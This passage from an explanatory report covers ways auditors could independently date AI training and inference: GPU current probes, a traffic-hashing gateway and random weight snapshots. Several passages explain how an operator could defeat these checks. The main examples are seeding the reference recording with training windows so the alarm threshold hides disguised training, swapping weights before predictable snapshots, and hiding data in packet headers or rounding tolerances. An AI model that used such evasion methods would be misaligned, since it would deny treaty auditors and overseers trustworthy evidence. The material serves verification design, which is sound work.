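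The absence of hum is not evidence of forgery, because professional equipment often rejects hum and the compression that sharing platforms apply weakens it. In video, some cameras capture the flicker of mains-powered lights, which is at twice the grid frequency, but the camera's own frame rate can produce a similar pattern. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (2026) found that software trying to identify the grid from a single clip returns a confident wrong answer instead of no answer. AI-generated video contains flicker about as strong as that in real footage, so investigators have to compare the flicker with an archive.

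The archive must cover the time when the recording was made. According to Wyton and Rehman, public archives exist for the United Kingdom and continental Europe, while access to American ones is restricted and China's are unpublished. Anyone can start an archive today by recording from a power socket, but it won't help date earlier recordings.

An auditor could record the chips' power use and network traffic while they work and compare both with the log. These records would take the place of mains hum, which can be present in an audio recording but not in an AI log. As with the hum, someone outside the operator's control has to make the records at the time.

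### The current that a chip draws

An auditor can clamp a sensor around a chip's power cable and measure the current without relying on the chip. This sensor measures only current, but can do so millions of times a second. The chip's own sensors can measure power, temperature and clock speed, but only tens of times a second, and the operator controls the machine that reports the readings.

Researchers first tried to recognise training using software that learned from labelled examples. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) did this with an auditor-owned probe on a single GPU. The software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for types of model absent from its examples. But it may misclassify new types of work. When Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran a published version on new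 recordings, it labelled every sample of a chip processing prompts as training.

Kimpson's own method, by contrast, needs no examples of prohibited work. The operator declares every kind of work that a chip will do, the auditor records the current during that work, and software flags anything that looks different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 chip at about 200,000 samples a second, roughly four times the usual rate for film sound. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored each by how much it differed from permitted work, which was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing prohibited training, including training Kimpson had disguised in several ways.

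In a simulation of continuous monitoring, the software examined a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The test day included 188 complete episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in which training shared a chip's time with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, presumably left over from the previous episode. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

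There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, and the false alarm came while it was idle. There were none during the 28 minutes of inference, but with so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. At that rate, an auditor with probes on thousands of chips could not investigate them all.

The timing is easily good enough for an audit. In the May example, further training turned checkpoint a41f into c93e between 01:00 and 04:30 on 9 May. The operator could delete that job, log the chips as idle and rewrite every record in the building, but an alarm that started at 01:00:03 on the auditor's clock and lasted three and a half hours would still contradict the log. However, the auditor could not tell from the current which checkpoint the job produced.

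An alarm also doesn't prove that the undeclared work was training. When Kimpson ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged runs that calculated updates to a model and then discarded them. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts questions and may have an innocent explanation.

The monitor has a blind spot that matters for dating. It checks whether a chip is doing some kind of declared work, but not whether that work matches the log entry for that minute. If the log lists a safety test from 09:00 to 12:10 and the chip sat idle, no alarm would sound. An auditor could add this check, since an idle chip draws much less current than a busy one. Enforcing a waiting period would be harder. A restricted model answering questions probably looks much like a permitted model of the same size and design,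 so the probe might miss its first use in research. (Both points are inferences, as Kimpson didn't test either.)

### How a bad reference recording hides training

Kimpson's method depends on the reference, the recordings of permitted work that the auditor makes at the start. The software learns what permitted work looks like from the first part of the reference and uses the second part to set a threshold, the score that 95% of the windows in that part stay below. Any window that scores above the threshold counts as suspicious.

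If a type of permitted work is missing from both parts, the result is what Kimpson calls a loud failure, and the auditor can see the mistake and record the missing work. In a test where the reference contained only answer-writing, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

A silent failure happens when the threshold is too high. Suppose the second part consists of 340 clean windows, and the operator secretly trains a model during another 18, which takes a minute and a half. Those 18 are just over 5% of the windows, so the 95% mark falls among the training scores, and the software treats scores like those as normal. In Kimpson's test, this was enough to hide every window of the disguised run that most resembled permitted work. Permitted work still scored below the threshold and set off no alarms, so the monitor would have appeared to the auditor to be working.

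Training in the first part of the reference has a similar effect, because the software learns to treat it as permitted. The monitor can also fail silently when nobody is cheating. When Kimpson left idle time out of the first part but included it in the second, the monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising an alarm.

An auditor can test the monitor by running some known training and checking that it raises an alarm. That would have exposed the mistake with idle time, but not the 18 bad windows, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of undisguised training. The test has to use training that is closer to permitted work. Kimpson also recommends that the auditor supervise the reference recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough check, a monitor using a short reference from one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors who compare a nuclear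 warhead with a template have a similar problem, because they first have to establish that the template is genuine.

The study used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about 2,400 times smaller than Meta's largest Llama 3. Kimpson did not test how well the method works for a company serving many models, which would have to declare and record far more kinds of work. The study also did not test the method against an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it.

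Measuring a whole building would need far fewer sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concluded that one passive power meter could catch most disguised training runs within a day, if the runs lasted long enough. However, the power readings were simulated.

### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

Power measurements can date activity but reveal little about its content. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in June 2026 would help establish the content. It would sit on every data link between the data centre and the outside world, just after the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. It would hash the contents of each group of packets (the small units of data that networks carry) and send the hashes to the auditor, and both sides could timestamp them.

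The gateway also overwrites parts of the packets' addressing information, because the operator could hide messages there. It makes the replacement values by combining two random numbers, one from each side. Each side commits to its number before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the values alone.

The auditor never receives the contents, so the operator must keep them in case the auditor asks about a hash. In a worst-case estimate for 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed, storing them would take 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Repetitive formatting around each word fragment takes up most of that space, so a real system could need much less.

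Suppose the gateway makes one hash for every 150 packets, and each packet carries one token of a model's answer. If the answer to one customer's question has 120 tokens and the next answer has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second.

If the auditor challenges that hash, the operator finds the questions and answers it covers and sends them to a secure facility. The facility runs the declared model on both questions, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the result matches the hash from the gateway, the auditor has good evidence that the declared work produced that traffic. This is re-execution, but the auditor has held the hash since the data left the building, so the operator can't produce a new answer to fit the log.

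The auditor doesn't need to challenge every hash. If a fraction *q* of the records is false and the auditor picks *k* hashes at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* = 0.001 and *k* = 3,200, this is 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96. An auditor who makes 3,200 challenges has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. The sample would contain 3.2 false records on average. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so 3,200 challenges are about as effective for a billion hashes as for a million.

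Random challenges are much less useful for finding a single event. If one false record among ten million hides the first use of a restricted model, 3,200 challenges have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. The auditor would do better to challenge records from a particular period.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that Cankaya posted in August 2026, describes a way to compare a log with independent measurements. The operator would supply a manifest, a list that matches ranges of timestamps to files. For example, an entry might indicate that the hashes between two times include those for the answer to a particular request. The auditor wouldn't have to trust the manifest, because the secure facility could check any entry against the hashes. The manifest would in effect be an AI log whose dates an outsider could test, as long as the work produced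 traffic over a monitored link.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for answers sent to outside customers, and training runs or internal tests may send nothing through it. The team is working on similar taps for the internal network, where chips exchange data during training.

The complete gateway is still untested. Cankaya and colleagues think that a small version, with one server to monitor and one to check the results, would take a small team of engineers a few months. They list several things that still need work:

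- Security specialists need to attack the design and look for weaknesses.
- Guards or sensors have to make sure that no data leaves by another route, such as a hidden radio. The gateway can't check this itself.
- The secure facility has to reproduce the model's answers exactly, because an operator could hide data in any tolerance for rounding differences. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak an entire large model in under three days.

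Some newer software can already reproduce answers exactly on identical hardware, so the last problem may be the easiest to solve.

### Snapshots of the weights at random moments

The gateway can't detect what happens inside a chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes having the chips record this themselves. At random moments, a chip's firmware (built-in software) would pause the work and copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. It would hash the copy and either keep the hash in protected storage or sign it and send it to a server that the auditor trusts. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

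The operator keeps the copies, along with the data, settings and checkpoints of every training run. An inspector later picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the operator must show which training run produced those weights, and the auditor tests the explanation by rerunning the computation.

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, *s*, that an auditor has to inspect in each period of *Tm* days:

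*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H* / (*a* × *T* × *C*)) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *Tm*)))] × (*Tm* / *T*)

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching a forbidden run, *H* is the size of the run in operations, *T* is its length in days, *a* is the number of operations a chip can do per day, *C* is the number of chips the operator owns, and *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

One row of Shavit's table is for a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly the EU threshold. The operator has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The auditor wants a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run, and inspects chips every 30 days. The calculation goes like this:

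- The run needs about 3,820 chips, or 3.82% of the total.
- A chip working on it for 30 days has a 95% chance of taking at least one snapshot, since 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95.
- A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.63% chance of containing evidence.
- The auditor has to inspect log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.0363) ≈ 62 chips every 30 days, or about 758 a year.

Shavit's table gives 771 a year. The small difference comes from the common approximation of log(1 − *x*) as −*x*. Either way, the auditor inspects fewer than 1% of the chips each year. A run a tenth of the size would need about ten times as many inspections.

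A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove that the run exceeded it, because the operator might have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees a 90% chance only for runs that continue to at least twice the limit, which here means about 2 × 10^25 operations.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to look for runs of this size anywhere in the world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast, it would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

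Shavit's aim was to find forbidden runs, but snapshots could also help to date permitted ones. With 3,820 chips each taking a snapshot every ten days, the run would produce about 382 a day, or one every four minutes. If each chip immediately sent the snapshot's hash to the auditor's server, the server could record hundreds of arrival times a day, at moments the operator didn't choose. If an operator claimed that training ended on 1 February, snapshots showing it progressing step by step through the rest of the month would contradict the claim.

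They might even reveal a first use. Shavit suggests in a footnote that auditors could check inference in a similar way. If a researcher ran a restricted model on eight chips for a day, as in the earlier example, those chips would take 0.8 snapshots on average, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%. With a single chip for an hour, it would be only 0.4%. (The dating and the first-use figures are inferences from Shavit's numbers.)

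The main difficulty is that the operator holds the chip that produces the evidence. Chipmakers would have to approve only firmware that takes snapshots. A capable attacker with physical access could still defeat this protection, so Shavit wants inspectors to check the chips for damage. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The firmware also has to find the weights in memory, and it can't easily tell training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

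### From the chip to the cable

Researchers have since worked on parts of Shavit's plan. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's tests for forged training histories, described earlier, check whether the operator's explanation of a snapshot is true. But much of the work on gathering evidence has moved outside the chip. Kimpson's probe and the gateway both work without changes to the AI chips.

Cankaya's August draft gives two reasons for this. First, rival states can't be sure that a chip made by the other side, or by a company under its control, has no hidden flaws, so the draft treats every processor as untrusted unless the party relying on it made it domestically. Second, new AI hardware takes years to reach data centres, but the draft's goal is equipment that engineers could add to existing buildings within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware being monitored.

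The contents of a chip's memory could still be useful as evidence. At a workshop in May 2026, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined a way to check the memory from outside. The auditor's equipment would send challenges that a machine can answer only if its memory holds what the operator says it does, or would require proof that the operator has erased it. Cankaya's draft lists a similar check as optional.

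### What each method can date, and how ready it is

The four methods date different things, and none covers everything in a log. The table combines the published results with the inferences above.

| Method | What it can date | Whom or what the auditor has to trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | A sound recording, to about a second at best | Whoever keeps the archive | Police have used it for years, but AI logs contain no hum |
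| Supply current | The start of undeclared work on a chip, to within seconds | The auditor's own probe and clock, and the reference recording | Tested on one chip |
| Gateway | Data crossing the boundary of a data centre, to about a tenth of a second | The auditor's own equipment, the guards and the secure facility | A design made mostly of parts already on sale |
| Weight snapshots | The weights in a chip's memory at random moments | The firmware, the chipmaker, the inspectors and the clock that dates the hashes | A design with several unsolved problems |

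The research field is very new. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya described a meeting of about 40 people, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, as the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. In August, Perrigo (2026) still described the people building the technology as a small group of engineers in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

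The May workshop, which FAR.AI organised with the Center for AI Safety, was larger, with over 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), concluded that many of the approaches were not yet ready for use at scale and described the work on power measurements as initial. Such measurements are noisy and coarse, but that could help in a treaty between rivals because they would reveal fewer trade secrets.

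Workshop participants were more optimistic about proving which version of a model is running, which seems possible with current methods. Some recent chips can already certify the software and model they have loaded, but this generally doesn't work yet for the largest models and requires trust in the manufacturer. Companies have their own reasons to want such proof, since it would also expose an insider who tampered with a model. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's answers to a specific set of weights.

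With a working version of that, an auditor could confirm that customers were using c93e, not a41f, on 10 May. Finding out when c93e finished training would take longer. The workshop report lists evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, among its directions for future research.
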